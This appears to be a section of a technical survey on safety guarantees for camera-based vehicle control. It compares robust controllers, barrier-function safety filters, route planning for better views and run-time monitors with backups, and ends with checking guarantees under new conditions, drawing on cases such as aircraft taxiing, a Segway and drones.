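DeepDECS chooses a controller from measured error rates, so its guarantees are probabilistic. A team that knows a bound on the perception error can instead design a controller that is safe for every error within that bound. This approach takes the network's errors as given and adapts the controller to them, whereas under a perception contract the controller is fixed and the network must meet its requirements.

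### Keeping the vehicle near its training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, treat the camera and the perception module as a single noisy "virtual sensor", which outputs part of the state, such as the vehicle's position, plus an error. They assume that the error grows only gradually as the vehicle moves away from the states in the training data:

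error ≤ R + S × (distance to the nearest training state)

R is the largest error on the training data, and S is the most the error can grow per metre from a training state. The team estimates S from extra images around each training state. The bound applies only within a certain radius of the training data.

The argument looks circular at this point, because the error stays small only if the vehicle stays near the training data, and the vehicle stays there only if the error is small. A second inequality, which holds for linear dynamics and a linear controller, resolves this:

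distance ≤ D + G × (largest error)

D is how far the vehicle would stray from the training states with perfect perception. G is the sensitivity of the loop, or the furthest that errors of up to 1 m can push the vehicle. If S × G is less than 1, the two inequalities together give

largest error ≤ (R + S × D) / (1 − S × G)

The published formula omits the S in front of D, but the proof produces it. Suppose R is 0.1 m, S is 0.2, D is 0.5 m and G is 2. The error then never exceeds 0.33 m, and the vehicle stays within 1.17 m of the training states. The guarantee holds if the error bound is valid at least that far out. If S were 0.5, S × G would be 1 and the formula would give no limit. The taxiing aircraft had the same problem when its heading bias grew too quickly with distance from the line.

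The designer therefore looks for a controller with a small enough G. A less sensitive controller usually follows its route less closely, which increases D, and the vehicle's dynamics limit how small either G or D can be. Dean, Matni and colleagues also prove that keeping G small is sometimes necessary. For certain systems, if S × G reaches 1, some error function with slope S makes the loop unstable, though a real network may not have that error function.

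The method was tested on two image-based tracking tasks. One used 64-by-64-pixel pictures of a blurry white circle, and the other used dashboard images from CARLA. In both, the moving object behaved like a point mass that can accelerate in any direction, which is simpler than a car. The CARLA tests used a convolutional network and ORB-SLAM, a program that matches visual features against a stored map.

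Over 200 runs, the robust controller kept the system close to the training data, while two standard designs drove it away until perception failed. The first standard design combines a Kalman filter with the controller that minimises average cost. The second plans for the worst case, as the robust controller does, but it minimises the worst deviation for errors of a fixed maximum size and does not account for errors that grow with distance from the training data.

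This error bound depends on where the vehicle is, so unlike a conformal bound, it remains valid when the designer changes the controller. But the analysis assumes each state produces one image, so it does not cover a change in the weather. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* instead uses a single error limit for a whole region. The designer must then show that the planned route, the tracking error and the effect of perception errors all fit inside that region.

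### A speed limit that allows for error

The equations of many vehicles are too nonlinear for this method. A control barrier function offers another approach. It is a function m of the state that is non-negative on the safe set, and the controller may only choose actions that satisfy

rate of change of m ≥ −γm

The designer chooses the gain γ. The smaller m is, the more slowly it may fall, and once m reaches zero it may not fall at all. A safety filter applies this rule to an existing controller by replacing any action that breaks the rule with the nearest action that satisfies it.

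Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 m from a wall. Its distance minus 2 m can serve as m, which falls at the robot's speed v towards the wall. With a gain of 0.5 per second and a distance of 10 m, the speed limit is

v ≤ 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 4 m/s

If the 10 m is an estimate that could be wrong by 1 m, the wall may be only 9 m away, so the robot should go no faster than 3.5 m/s, the limit at that distance.

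Dean, Taylor and colleagues extend this reasoning to any system in which the rate of change of m has the form P(x) + Q(x)u. P is the change that happens without any action, and Q(x)u is the effect of the action u. Their measurement-robust condition uses only the estimate x̂:

P(x̂) + Q(x̂)u − a − b|u| ≥ −γm(x̂)

With a largest error of ε, the two extra terms are

a = ε(L_P + γL_m)

b = εL_Q

Each L is a Lipschitz constant, the most a quantity can change per unit change in the state. The term a covers uncertainty about the safety margin and about how the system moves by itself. The term b covers uncertainty about what the action will do, so its contribution grows with the size of the action. Moving from the estimate to the true state can worsen the original inequality by at most a + b|u|, so an action that passes the stricter test also satisfies the original rule at the true state. This holds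 at every moment, whether the errors persist or change sign.

For the robot, P is 0 and Q is −1 everywhere, so a is 0.5 and b is 0, which again gives a limit of 3.5 m/s. If the floor is uneven and the ratio of actual to commanded speed changes by up to 0.1 per metre, b is 0.1. Where the ratio is 1 at the estimated position, the limit then falls to 3.5/1.1, or about 3.2 m/s.

The condition can also be turned into a requirement for the perception module. If the size of the action is unlimited, some action satisfies the condition as long as the error is below at least one of these limits:

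- |Q|/L_Q, below which a stronger action in the right direction always helps
- (P + γm)/(L_P + γL_m), below which the system can safely do nothing

For the robot on the uneven floor, these limits are 10 m and 8 m. Dean, Taylor and colleagues halve the limits, express them in terms of the true state, and use them to decide where to collect training images. States that tolerate less error need more images nearby.

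### Tests on a Segway

Dean, Taylor and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch within limits. They estimated position and pitch from camera images using kernel ridge regression, a simpler method than a neural network, trained on 800 images. From the same starting state, the Segway left the safe set under a standard barrier filter but stayed inside it under the robust filter. The largest estimation error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the limit of 0.2 that the theorem assumed. They estimated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between points on a grid, which could miss steeper slopes between those points.

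In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) ran the first hardware test, driving a Segway at 1 m/s towards a line it was not allowed to cross. They assumed a position error of up to 0.4 m, based on measurements of the true position. With the standard filter, the Segway crossed the line even though its estimated position stayed on the safe side. With the robust filter, both the estimated and true positions stayed on the safe side. The position estimates came from a commercial tracking camera, so the test supports the control method but provides little evidence about learned perception.

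### Planning a route with a better view

A barrier filter considers only the current moment and accepts whatever view the camera has. VISION-SLS, the method by Leeman and colleagues, plans a whole run and can choose a route along which the images are more informative. It has three stages:

1. DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, converts each image into features. A smaller network reduces these to a few numbers, which it learns to make a linear function of the state.
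2. The team compares these numbers with the linear function on labelled images and fits an error limit that varies with the vehicle's position.
3. An optimiser chooses the route and the feedback rule together. It calculates a tube around the route, meaning a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach despite disturbances and perception errors, and keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.

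The optimiser also penalises wide tubes, which favours paths where perception errors are small. In one test, a simulated car crossed a car park under an overhead camera, with a nearly opaque patch hiding the middle. VISION-SLS steered the car around the patch.

Leeman and colleagues compared their method with two other controllers. One, a certainty-equivalent controller, plans its route as if perception were perfect. The other looks for informative views but leaves no safety margin. The table gives the share of 750 simulated runs in which each method violated a constraint.

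| System | Measurements | VISION-SLS | Certainty-equivalent | No safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving in a plane | Noisy position | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| Car | Overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Quadrotor | Onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid robot | Joint angles and body position | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Leaving out the safety margin caused more violations than planning as if perception were perfect on all four systems, although the difference was small for the moving point. Planning for a better view helped only in the first two tasks. In the humanoid task the measurement error is the same everywhere, so no route is more informative than another. For the quadrotor, VISION-SLS produced narrower tubes but no fewer violations. (The paper's text also describes the certainty-equivalent quadrotor hitting obstacles, which contradicts its own table.)

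The proof guarantees that the car never violates a constraint if all its assumptions hold, but two of them did not. The fitted error limit covered only 99 percent of 500 test states, even with 1,500 calibration images. The software also left out the error from approximating the dynamics as linear around the route, which the proof requires it to include. Either problem could explain the 1.6 percent violation rate.

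The team also ran a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, through an office using its onboard camera. It avoided the furniture in all three runs, but three successes show only that the failure rate is below about 63 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Planning took nearly six seconds, too long to repeat for every image.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The methods described so far need an estimate of the state, or at least a few numbers that depend on it in a known way. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) train end-to-end controllers, which need neither. They model the camera with a generative network, as Katz and colleagues did for taxiing, and try to make the controller safe for every image the network can produce.

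Verifying a controller from every starting state takes a lot of computation, so Ma and colleagues draw 2,000 starting states at random and check that the vehicle stays safe from each one for a fixed number of steps. They then subtract a margin given by Hoeffding's inequality from the share of states that pass. At 95 percent confidence the margin is 0.03, so if every sampled state passed, the result would guarantee safety from at least 97 percent of starting states. The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it covers the worst case over images but is statistical over starting states.

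Training begins with a controller that imitates a conventional one. A verification program then calculates upper and lower limits on the cross-track error over several steps, and further training is designed to shrink these limits without changing the controller's behaviour too much. This training returns more often to the starting states that are hardest to verify, and gradually increases the number of steps.

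Ma and colleagues tested the method on taxiing in X-Plane, lane following in CARLA, and a one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city. They compared it with three safe reinforcement learning methods, one of which also uses verification during training. Their controllers were guaranteed safe from a larger share of starting states than any of the three baselines, and followed the line about equally well.

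These guarantees assume that every real image is within a fixed distance of one the generator can produce, but the paper gives no value for that distance. The images were only 8 by 16 pixels, in grayscale. For the miniature city, the team adapted the CARLA generator using 400 hand-labelled photographs, a small sample to support a claim about every image the car might see.

### What each method requires

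All four methods need a model of the vehicle's motion. They differ in the kind of model they can use and in what the team must know about perception.

| Method | Dynamics | Required knowledge of perception | Duration of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust linear control | Linear | Error on the training data and how fast it grows nearby | Unlimited |
| Measurement-robust barrier function | Nonlinear, but linear in the action | Largest error for each image | Unlimited, if a suitable action always exists |
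| VISION-SLS | Nonlinear and smooth | Error limit for each region | One planned run |
| Semi-probabilistic training | Nonlinear | Largest distance between real and generated images | A fixed number of steps |

The barrier method also needs Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the barrier function. A single constant for the whole safe set must be large enough for the region where the function changes fastest, which makes the filter unnecessarily cautious elsewhere. VISION-SLS avoids some of this caution by letting its bound on perception error vary with position.

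### When the assumed error limit is wrong

The robot near the wall must stay at least 2 m away, and it stops when its estimated distance is 3 m. If the estimate is correct, the robot gives up 1 m of usable space. If the estimate is 1 m too low, it gives up 2 m. If the estimate is 1.5 m too high, the robot stops 1.5 m from the wall, which is half a metre too close.

Under the robust linear method, an underestimated error can have a larger effect, because it also pushes the vehicle further from the training data. In the numerical example above, raising R by 0.1 m raises the limit on the error by 0.17 m. If the vehicle leaves the radius in which the bound is valid, the error no longer has a guaranteed limit.

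One response is to increase the margin when an image looks unfamiliar. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) make the error limit in the barrier condition proportional to an uncertainty score for each measurement. They simulated a small race car whose lidar network had learned to locate round obstacles up to 0.5 m in radius, then tested it on squares, triangles and stars up to 2 m across. One version of the score measures disagreement among several networks. The other, called SCOD, needs only one network and compares each input with the training data. The table gives the results of 1,000 runs with each filter.

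| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Both margins prevented collisions, but the larger one left the car stuck in two thirds of its runs. The SCOD margin covered the actual error in distance only 21 percent of the time and the error in angle 54 percent of the time. The theorem's assumption was therefore usually false, so the absence of collisions is an experimental result, not a proved one. Yun and Azizan did not test a filter with a fixed margin, so the comparison does not show that adapting the margin is better than keeping it fixed.

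Unusual calibration data can make a cautious controller get stuck much more often. When Yun and Azizan included a few more outliers in the SCOD calibration set, the factor that sets the distance margin more than doubled, and the share of runs in which the car got stuck rose from 9.7 to 71.7 percent.

*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar trade-off on a real robot with a depth camera. A filter with a fixed margin braked earlier and followed its route less closely. A filter with no margin violated the safety limit, and so did one whose margin did not adapt to changes in the camera's uncertainty.

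A controller with a very large robustness margin may tolerate less estimation error than one with a moderate margin. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) explains that very large robustness terms can make the controller's action change sharply in response to tiny changes in the estimate. The same estimation error then causes a larger error in the action.

Making the perception module more robust can also make it less accurate. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) prove this tradeoff in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*. An estimator tuned for the lowest average error on its training data tends to perform poorly when the sensor behaves differently in operation. More varied training data helps, but makes the estimator less accurate in normal conditions.

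### When no action satisfies the condition

If the robot's estimated distance from the wall is 2.5 m, the robust condition requires it to reverse at 0.25 m/s or faster. A robot that cannot reverse has no action that satisfies the condition. But if the true distance is at least 2 m, the robot stays safe by standing still, so the condition, though sufficient for safety, is not necessary.

Many vehicles have no such option. To brake, a Segway has to lean back, and to lean back it first has to roll its wheels forward. When it is too close to the line, no action can stop it in time. Cosner and colleagues therefore simulate a backup controller for one second ahead. They count a state as safe only if the backup controller would keep the Segway behind the line for that second and bring it to a set of states where it can balance indefinitely. With perfect estimates, a safe action always exists because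 the backup controller provides one. With estimation errors, the proof has to assume that some action also satisfies the stricter conditions.

Software for these filters usually includes a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition at a high penalty. This ensures that the filter always returns an action, but the theorem does not guarantee safety when the slack is above zero. Developers who call such a filter provably safe should also report how often it used the slack. Frequent use means the error limit is too large for the vehicle and its task, so the team needs a more accurate network, a slower vehicle or a larger safe area.

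## Monitoring and correcting perception during operation

A robust controller is safe only while the perception error stays below the assumed limit, and the controller does not check this. A perception contract cannot provide the check directly, because it lists the allowed estimates for each true state, and the true state is unknown during operation. Suppose the network in the one-number car reports an offset of 0.5 m to the right. This estimate meets the 0.8 m contract if the car is really 1 m to the right, but violates it if the car is 0.5 m to the left. Telling the two cases apart requires information about the true offset, which is what the network is there to estimate.

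A run-time monitor therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as a second sensor or the image itself. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) defines two ways a monitor can fail on a sequence of observations. It misses an alarm when it stays silent during an unsafe sequence, and it gives a false alarm when it raises one during a safe sequence. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) points out that even an ideal monitor can misjudge the risk, because it receives observations and not states. If two positions on the runway produce the same picture and only one leads off the edge, a monitor that has only the picture cannot tell them apart.

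### Run-time assurance for taxiing

Most monitored systems follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha introduced. A high-performance controller that nobody can verify runs the vehicle, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified backup when the vehicle approaches danger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup need not do everything the main controller does. For a taxiing aircraft, a backup that stops on the runway may be enough.

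*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an architecture that Collins Aerospace built for Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network steers the aircraft, while three conventional monitors estimate the cross-track error independently of it. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data.

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
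|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity measured by GPS | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centre line by edge and pattern detection | If GPS is missing or less accurate; also resets the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations from the last good estimate | If GPS and computer vision are both missing |
| Confidence | Compares the input with the training data | To resume after slowing or stopping |

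A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, along with a proof that the programs meet those specifications. The proof covers the programs' logic but not the accuracy of the monitors, whose estimates can drift. A constant error of 0.1 m/s in the GPS velocity produces an error of 1 m in the estimated offset after 10 seconds. For the inertial monitor, a constant acceleration error of 0.02 m/s² produces an offset error of 1 m after 10 seconds and 4 m after 20.

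The manager bases its orders on both the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest. Suppose an aircraft points 10 degrees outwards, takes one second to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². It would stop 3.0 m further from the centre line if it started at 5 m/s, but only 1.0 m further if it started at 2.5 m/s. Slowing down therefore lets the aircraft continue in places where it would otherwise have to stop, and gives the network time to recover.

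Cofer tested the system with deliberately defective networks. One was trained only on morning images and run at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These were demonstrations, and Cofer does not give the number of runs or the rates of missed and false alarms. Cofer also reports no taxi run with this architecture on a real aircraft. It is unclear whether this was the system that stopped the small test aircraft in DARPA's live exercise.

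*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later use of run-time assurance to avoid collisions between a test aircraft and an intruder. The network planned routes from positions that aircraft broadcast by radio, so the work has little bearing on monitoring a camera. However, Cofer listed perception networks as the hardest to verify.

The 2020 talk also raised a problem with the whole approach, which is that the monitors and backup may be no easier to verify than the network. The GPS and inertial monitors avoid this by using simple calculations. The computer vision monitor is harder to justify because it has to find a painted line in a picture, and dirt on the lens it shares with the network could mislead both.

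### Monitors trained on failures of the whole loop

Many monitors, such as the neuron-rule guard for TaxiNet, flag images that look unfamiliar or that the network is likely to misread. Perception errors are often harmless, but even small ones sometimes take the aircraft off the runway. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, therefore trained a monitor to predict what happens to the aircraft instead.

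They used the backward calculation from the earlier search for failures, which finds every state from which TaxiNet steers the aircraft off the runway. They repeated it for three runways, two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and two cloud conditions, with a time limit of 8 seconds. For each of these 12 combinations, they drew 20,000 random states and rendered the images. They labeled an image dangerous if its state was one of those the calculation had found, which avoided labeling by hand. They then trained a standard image classifier to predict the label from the image alone.

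The team tested the monitor on the same three runways and two new ones at 5 pm, a time of day missing from its training data. Its recall, the share of dangerous images it caught, was between 90.3 and 97.4 percent, and its overall accuracy was between 89.7 and 98.2 percent. It had learned to flag the side markings that TaxiNet mistakes for the centre line, and to treat some views as dangerous by day but safe at night, when lights along the centre line help TaxiNet.

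Two other kinds of monitor did worse. One compared five copies of TaxiNet trained from different starting parameters and raised an alarm when they disagreed. In some dangerous states all five made the same mistake with high confidence, and near the middle of the runway they disagreed in safe states. The other used SCOD, the score that compares an input with the training data. It did better than the first but still missed many failing states.

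Chakraborty and colleagues later used conformal prediction to set the monitor's alarm threshold. They ranked the monitor's scores on dangerous images kept out of training and chose a threshold that at least 99.5 percent of new dangerous images should exceed. This lowered the threshold from a 50 percent estimated chance of danger to about 2 percent. The table gives the results for evening images.

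| Threshold | Recall, average | Accuracy, average | Accuracy, San Francisco in clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| Set on images from the training conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% | 72.3% |
| Reset with images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 67.0% |

The second row falls short of 99.5 percent because the guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same source as the ranked ones. The ranked images included no evening images and neither of the two new runways. Resetting the threshold restored the average recall but required labelled images from the place and time in question.

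The drawback is that the monitor also flags some safe images. Recall at San Francisco was 99.9 percent with both of the stricter thresholds, so almost all the mistakes there were false alarms. With the last threshold, false alarms made up about a third of the test images. However, the test states were spread over the whole runway, and the alarm rate could be very different for an aircraft that mostly stays near the centre line.

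Most of the missed failures were close to the boundary of the failing set, where nearly identical images can have opposite labels. The monitor also did poorly on images of yellow lines on one of the new runways. These lines caused TaxiNet to make errors but did not appear in the monitor's training data.

### What the slowing backup achieved

When Gupta and colleagues' monitor flags an image, the backup reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s. TaxiNet resumes normal control at the first image that passes. In one test condition, this reduced the share of starting states that led off the runway from 25.75 to 18.24 percent. With the later monitor, the share fell to 14.83 percent. Running the monitor slowed the system from 33 to 25 images a second.

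This backup takes a long time to stop the aircraft. At 25 images a second, continuous alarms reduce the speed by 0.25 m/s every second, so an aircraft at 5 m/s takes 20 seconds and 50 m to stop. After 8 seconds it has covered 32 m, compared with 40 m at constant speed. Some of the states that dropped out of the failing set may therefore still lead the aircraft off the runway after the time limit.

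The motion model also makes slowing down look more effective than it would be under the steering formulas in the first section, because it lets the aircraft turn at the commanded rate whatever its speed. In those formulas, the turning rate is proportional to speed, so an aircraft that slows down with the same steering angle follows the same path and only gets more images per metre. If it has mistaken a side marking for the centre line, the extra images will not help, and slowing down helps only if the aircraft stops in time.

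The training labels mark states from which TaxiNet fails, whether or not the backup could still prevent the failure. For example, an aircraft 9.9 m from the centre line and pointing outwards is in the failing set, but braking will not keep it within 10 m. A monitor with perfect recall could therefore still raise some alarms too late.

### From an estimate to the states that could have produced it

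A system can work out which true states are compatible with a doubtful estimate instead of rejecting it. An inverse contract gives, for each estimate, the set of true states in which the perception contract allows that estimate. In the one-number car, an estimate of 0.5 m and an error limit of 0.8 m mean that the true offset is between −0.3 and 1.3 m. If the network conforms to its contract, this set always contains the true state.

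In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra learned such sets for the quadcopter that had to find its landing pad. Its camera software located a printed marker on the pad with a conventional, non-learned algorithm. A motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's own position, and most of the error came from a delay between the two systems. They trained a small neural network on 5,000 measurements to output an ellipsoid around the pad's likely position. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the pad. It also penalised large ellipsoids, because one that filled the room would always contain the pad but wouldn't help locate it.

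If the ellipsoid fits inside a box of 10 by 10 by 5 cm, the quadcopter flies to it and switches off its motors. Otherwise, it flies to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measures again. If the pad is inside the ellipsoid, any landing under this rule is within the permitted distance.

In the ten landing trials described earlier, the baseline that trusted every measurement succeeded once. The ten successes with the learned sets show only that the failure rate is below about 26 percent, with 95 percent confidence. On new measurements, the ellipsoid missed the pad 0.19 percent of the time. (The team describes about 300 measurements, but a single miss in 300 would give a rate of 0.33 percent.) That rate averages over all measurements, but the quadcopter lands only when the ellipsoid is small, and small ellipsoids may miss more often. When the team increased the camera's delay without retraining,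 the rate rose to 11.05 percent.

### Acting on the riskiest state

Miao and colleagues applied inverse contracts to the simulated cruise-control system that had failed in 45 of 54 scenarios. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose parameters are random variables, so it gives a different answer each time it runs. Running it repeatedly on one estimate produces a set of possible true states. The system discards those outside the invariant, picks the riskiest of the rest and passes it to the unchanged controller. For instance, if the distance to the car ahead could be anything from 22 to 38 m, the controller acts as if it were 22 m.

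The team proved that the corrected system never leaves the invariant if three conditions hold:

- The controller is safe when it knows the true state.
- The set always contains the true state.
- Any action that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state.

The last condition is reasonable for following distance, since braking hard enough for a 22 m gap is also hard enough for a 38 m gap. It can fail for lane keeping, where the right action depends on which side of the centre the car is on. Suppose the one-number car's network estimates 0 m, so the true offset is between −0.8 and 0.8 m. Both ends of this range are equally risky. If the system picks 0.8 m and the true offset is −0.8 m, the controller moves the car 0.4 m the wrong way, to −1.2 m, which is outside the lane limit. With the uncorrected estimate, the car would have stayed at −0.8 m. Miao and colleagues chose the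 weights in their risk measure by trial to satisfy this condition, but did not prove that the weights satisfy it.

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. Those 33 scenarios took 2.8 percent longer on average than runs in which the controller knew the true state, and the increases ranged from 1.0 to 5.2 percent. Completion time is a coarse measure of interference, because a brief swerve hardly affects it. In one run, the set widened as the road curved, and the controller steered much harder than necessary.

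In the other 12, the conformance failures found in the logs violated the second condition, so the theorem did not apply. But these failures may not be the whole explanation, because many of the successful runs probably contained them too. On data from scenarios not used in training, the set missed the true state 8.8 percent of the time.

The number of failures also varied with the steering controller. Nine of the 12 occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three drove the same tracks in the same weather. Some controllers may tolerate a miss better or keep the car in states where misses are rarer.

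### What the guarantee requires of the monitor and the backup

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, criticise designs that assume a safe backup is always available. For example, landing is not a safe backup for a drone that loses its vision over a busy road. At each step, their controller makes two plans for the next few steps. The normal plan uses the camera. The fallback plan uses only measurements that stay reliable when the camera fails, and it must end in a recovery set, a set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without the camera. Both plans start with the same action, so if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the vehicle can still follow the rest of the fallback plan.

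In a simulation of the road problem, the drone slowed before the road and kept the option of landing on the near side until it found a plan that could reach the far side. A drone that planned its fallback only after the camera failed came down on the road.

For the whole system to be safe, an engineer has to establish four things:

1. **The backup holds.** From every state in the recovery set, the backup keeps the vehicle there, using only its own measurements.
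2. **The backup is always within reach.** Until the alarm, the normal controller keeps the vehicle in states from which the backup can safely reach the recovery set, for every perception error up to a stated limit.
3. **The alarm is in time.** The monitor raises an alarm no later than the first estimate whose error exceeds that limit.
4. **The switch is fast enough.** The backup takes over within the delay that the second proof allows.

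An engineer can prove the first two from a model of the vehicle. The third concerns images, so Sinha and colleagues support it with calibration runs in which they know the true state. They take the monitor's score at the first excessive error in each run, and set the threshold so that a chosen share δ of such errors may go undetected. If n calibration runs contain an excessive error, the probability that a new run is safe is at least

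1 − δ − 1/(n + 1) − s

where s measures how much the situations at the first excessive error differ between calibration and operation. With 99 such runs, a δ of 0.04 and no difference in conditions, the guarantee is 95 percent. With fewer than 20 such runs, the monitor can guarantee 95 percent only by raising an alarm every time. The bound does not depend on how good the monitor's score is. A poor score leads to more false alarms, not more missed errors.

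The formula counts runs instead of images, so it avoids the problem of correlated errors within a run. It covers only one switch, because in this design the vehicle never returns to camera control after an alarm. Cofer's system and the slowing backup for TaxiNet both allow that return. A proof for those systems would also have to show that the vehicle is in a state from which its backup can recover when the network resumes control, and that the monitor does not allow the switch back too early.

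Sinha and colleagues tested their method on taxiing in X-Plane, with a network trained on clear mornings. Without a fallback, the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The fallback could rely only on measurements of the aircraft's speed, which are enough to stop but not to steer. With the monitor and the fallback, the system met its safety target with few false alarms, and calibration took far fewer examples than training the network.

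### Delay and independence

The fourth requirement must use the longest possible delay, which can be much longer than the average. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) measured how long a vehicle's Simplex system takes to determine whether a controller is still safe. The longest time was 4.13 ms, almost 150 times the average of 0.028 ms, though both fit within the vehicle's 50 ms control period. The total delay also includes the time to detect the error and the time the vehicle takes to respond.

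Limiting how fast the controller may act can give a backup time to take over when the perception estimate is wrong. The one-number car must stay within 1 m of the centre, and with errors of up to 0.8 m it stays within 0.9 m. If the engineer caps each sideways move at 0.1 m, even a completely wrong estimate can take the car only to 1 m in one step. A backup that then holds the car in place has one step to take over. If it takes two steps, the car could reach 1.1 m.

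The backup also needs a source of information that does not fail when the network does. Chakraborty and colleagues tried a second backup for TaxiNet that steers by GPS, and it also shrank the set of failing states. They simulated the GPS by adding fresh random noise to the true state, with a standard deviation of 1 m in position and 1 degree in heading. A real receiver's error can last for many seconds, which would take the aircraft off the line just as a biased network does.

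*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) gives a car's backup its own obstacle detector, which uses lidar and a conventional algorithm. The algorithm provably detects any obstacle above a minimum height that increases with distance. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. In an earlier version, the backup could only respond with a full stop, so it interrupted many drives unnecessarily. The new version first reports the violated constraint to the learned system, which can then propose another action. The backup stops the car only if that action also fails the check.

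The new version also lets the backup use the learned system's lane boundaries, so it need not stop for an obstacle outside the car's path. Bansal and colleagues analyse when this is acceptable by tracing which programs depend on which. They class lane detection as independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output, even if both use the same sensor. Fog could still cause errors in both at once. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore requires a safety case for a Simplex system to examine shared sensors, power supplies, processors and timing, as well as the monitor and the backup.

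## Checking the guarantee in conditions it was not built for

A run-time monitor deals with bad estimates while the vehicle is moving. Before an automated taxiing system starts work at a new airport, or continues into its first winter, engineers can check in advance whether the existing guarantee still holds. In the loop equation from the first section, a change of light, weather, camera or airport leaves the dynamics f and the controller g as they were. It changes the images, and through them the relation between the true state and the network's estimate. (Some changes go further. Rain also reduces the tyres' grip, and a narrower runway makes more states unsafe.)

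The amount of rechecking depends on the kind of guarantee. With a perception contract, the control proof remains valid and the team repeats only the conformance test. A proof based on generated images needs a generator that can produce images of the new conditions, and a new verification run. A Markov chain needs a new confusion matrix, and a robust controller needs a new error limit. In each case, the new images have to include states that the vehicle rarely visited before, because different perception errors will lead it to different states.

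### A range for each error rate

The TaxiNet Markov chain used a single number for most error rates. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao, Mitra and Ruchkin use a range for each rate and then calculate how likely it is that the rates in a new environment fall within those ranges.

The method divides the true states and the estimates into small tiles, collects many estimates in each state tile, and counts how often each estimate tile occurs. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula, converts each count into a range for the true probability. Suppose that at one place on a runway the network puts the aircraft on the wrong side of the line in 20 of 200 images. The measured error rate is 10 percent, and the 95 percent interval runs from 6.2 to 15.0 percent.

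The dynamics and controller then determine which tiles the vehicle can move to from each combination of true state and estimate. Because a tile contains many states, several next tiles may be possible, and the model allows any of them, which makes it an interval Markov decision process. A model checker such as PRISM uses the least favourable probabilities in the ranges and the least favourable moves to compute the lowest possible probability of a safe run. If two wrong-side estimates in a row take the aircraft off the runway, and new errors occur independently, the failure probability is 1 percent at the measured rate and 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 percent, in the worst case.

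For a new environment, such as dusk, the team collects new estimates and uses Bayes' theorem. It begins with a prior that treats all possible error rates as equally likely, updates it with the new counts, and calculates the probability that the new rates lie within the old ranges. With 100 images taken at dusk, the example gives these results:

| Wrong-side estimates in 100 new images | Probability that the new rate is between 6.2 and 15.0 percent |
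|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 20 | 7% |

With 2 errors, the network is probably more accurate at dusk than it was before, yet the environment fails the check because the calculation measures whether the new error rates match the old ones. In this example the team could drop the lower limit. When each state has many possible estimates, it is harder to know which changes are harmless, since fewer errors of one kind mean more estimates of another.

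### The nested guarantee

The method produces one probability inside another. Let E be the original environment and E′ the new one. For the original environment, the guarantee is

P[ P(a run in E is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability is over runs, and β is the worst-case failure probability from the model checker. The outer probability is over the datasets that the team might have collected. For at most a fraction α of these datasets, the ranges would miss the true error rates, and the bound might then be wrong.

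For the new environment, the intended guarantee is

P[ P(a run in E′ is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ

Here 1 − γ is the probability that the new environment fits the model. In the dusk example with 10 errors, there is an 86 percent probability that at least 97.75 percent of runs are safe.

The paper's second theorem, as printed, differs from this because its inner probability refers to runs in the old environment, in both the main text and the appendix. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the proof defines the safe run as one in the new environment and makes sense only with that reading. The theorem also describes the outer probability as one over new datasets, but the method calculates a degree of belief given one dataset, which depends on the prior. A team that reports 86 percent is therefore not claiming that the method would be right in 86 of 100 new environments.

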